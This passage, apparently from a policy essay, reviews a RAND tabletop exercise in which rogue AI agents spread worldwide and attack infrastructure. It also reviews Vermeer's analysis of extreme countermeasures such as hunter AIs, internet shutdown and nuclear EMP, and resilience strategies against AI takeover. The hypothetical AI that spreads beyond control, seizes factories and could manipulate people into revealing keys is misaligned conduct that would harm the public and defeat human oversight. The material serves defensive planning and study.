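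The organisers first told participants that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew what they wanted.

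In the first half, participants favoured very different responses depending on whom they suspected.

| Suspected attacker | Response | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and mobilise to forestall further moves, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Form a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

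A government can hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it on network security in the same week. Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that the attacker is a rogue AI and a 40% chance that it is China. If they cooperate with China, there is a 40% chance that they are sharing their plans with the attacker. More intelligent officials might weigh the risks better or think of a quicker way to identify the attacker, but they couldn't reduce that 40% just by thinking harder. They would need evidence, much of which would belong to the private companies whose networks were under attack. Participants in all four exercises wanted the government to trace AI attacks faster.

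They also worried about what might come next, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. In every exercise they wanted to shut down the machines most at risk, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which machines were most vulnerable or how to get the owners to act in time. In the two exercises that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to help by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

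The organisers decided in advance that the AI would spread around the world, so the exercise can't show how likely such an attack is or whether people would have stopped it earlier. It also didn't compare more and less capable decision-makers. But it does show experienced people getting stuck because they lacked facts and the means to act, which greater intelligence alone would not have given them.

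### Last resorts

Many participants thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to an AI that had spread so widely. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three extreme measures. He assumed that the AI was spreading globally and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He looked for measures the United States might be able to take quickly and alone, and left out local ones such as cutting power to a data centre.

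Specialised AI tools come closest to LeCun's proposal, and Vermeer describes two kinds. *Digital vermin* would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needed. *Hunter/killer AI* would track down the rogue AI and delete it. Both would need advanced hacking skills and would have to keep adapting as the rogue AI fought back. Vermeer treats an off switch for the vermin as optional, partly because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards.

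The hunter/killer AI would have a large advantage in computing power, because it could use entire data centres that people had set aside for it, while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. Vermeer thinks this might be enough to make up for the restrictions needed to keep the hunter under human control. But he also thinks a restricted hunter might be unable to compete with an unrestricted opponent, in which case LeCun's defensive AI could not be both trustworthy and effective. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, though still highly speculative.

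Shutting down the global internet would make it harder for the rogue AI to spread and to coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three ways of doing this:

- **Routing.** The largest network providers could stop telling other networks how to reach them, which would make nearly the whole internet unreachable. But almost all of them would have to act at once, and most are probably outside the United States.
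- **Names.** The *domain name system* translates the names of websites into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its central servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in allied countries. This makes it an easier target, but most lookups would keep working for about a day, and Vermeer doubts that a very capable AI would depend on the system.
- **Cables.** Networks connect to each other at more than 1,000 exchange points, and there are over 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disabling the 10 to 20 most important exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Cutting every connection would be impossible in any useful amount of time.

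Any of these would disrupt payments, public safety, traffic control and military operations. Even a complete shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every computer it had reached, and organise that work without the internet.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. A pulse at full strength, about 50,000 volts per metre, would induce 500 volts in a conductor one centimetre long, which might destroy a small component connected to it. Inside a windowless building with metal siding, the pulse would be ten times weaker and would induce about 50 volts. Large computing centres may also shield their equipment well, and Vermeer sees no practical way to find out how much would survive without setting off a real pulse.

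One explosion would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's roughly 150 million square kilometres of land would take about 150 explosions. The pulses could cripple the power grids and communications that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable even against an AI that threatens human survival.

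He thinks a combination of measures might work better than any one of them, but that even this might not be enough. He concludes that existing tools probably can't stop an AI that has spread around the world, that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore extremely important.

His pessimism applies to an AI that people failed to stop early. Suppose an AI started as one copy and doubled its number of copies every week. After one week, defenders might need to disconnect only two computers. After 81 days, the time it took for the Philadelphia police to hear about the false tip, there would be about 3,000 copies. The growth rate is invented, but the example shows why a mediocre defender who notices on the first day may do better than a brilliant one who notices in the third month.

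### Preparing instead of outwitting

The participants in RAND's exercise also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was attacking. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. They also wanted backups for essential services such as finance, food and health care. For example, a hospital that can work from paper records for a week can keep running before anyone knows whether the attacker is a government, a gang or an AI.

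Such preparation is much easier for the defender than outwitting the threat. Ordinary hospital staff can set up the paper system over several months and practise using it, without having to predict the attacker's plan or respond within minutes.

Limiting the damage from an attack can also be cheaper than building a better defence. Suppose a successful attack would cost a company $10 million, and its defences stop 90% of attacks. Each attempted attack then costs it an average of $1 million. Improving the defences to stop 99% would cut that average to $100,000. Keeping the existing defences and installing backups that limit the damage from a successful attack to $1 million would cut it by the same amount.

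Preparation might even work against a superintelligent AI. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that such an AI would still face the limits of computation, information theory and physics. A limit from information theory protects the *one-time pad*, a cipher that combines a message with a random key of the same length that is used only once. The coded text is equally consistent with every possible message of that length, so no amount of intelligence can recover the right one without the key. Similarly, software can't turn a valve that has no motor. People remain the weak point, since an AI might persuade someone to reveal the key or turn the valve.

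The Effective Altruism Forum essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* adds that giving an AI good goals doesn't protect anyone from a different AI that obeys a criminal or a hostile state. Infrastructure that could withstand a superintelligence would protect people from that AI too. Other RAND researchers want resilience to play a larger part in American strategy. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends measures to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, without relying on winning the race to AGI or slowing it down. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience and risk management should be central to any national AI strategy.

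Doing this thoroughly enough is difficult, since even the strong controls on AISI's hardest test network failed. Private companies own much of the infrastructure and have little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits others. Untested backups may also fail when needed.

Backups don't help with harm that can't be undone. A company can restore records that an AI has deleted, but it can't restore customers' privacy once the records are on a thief's server. It can limit that harm by keeping fewer records, since its bookkeeping agent can't copy former customers' details that the company has already deleted.
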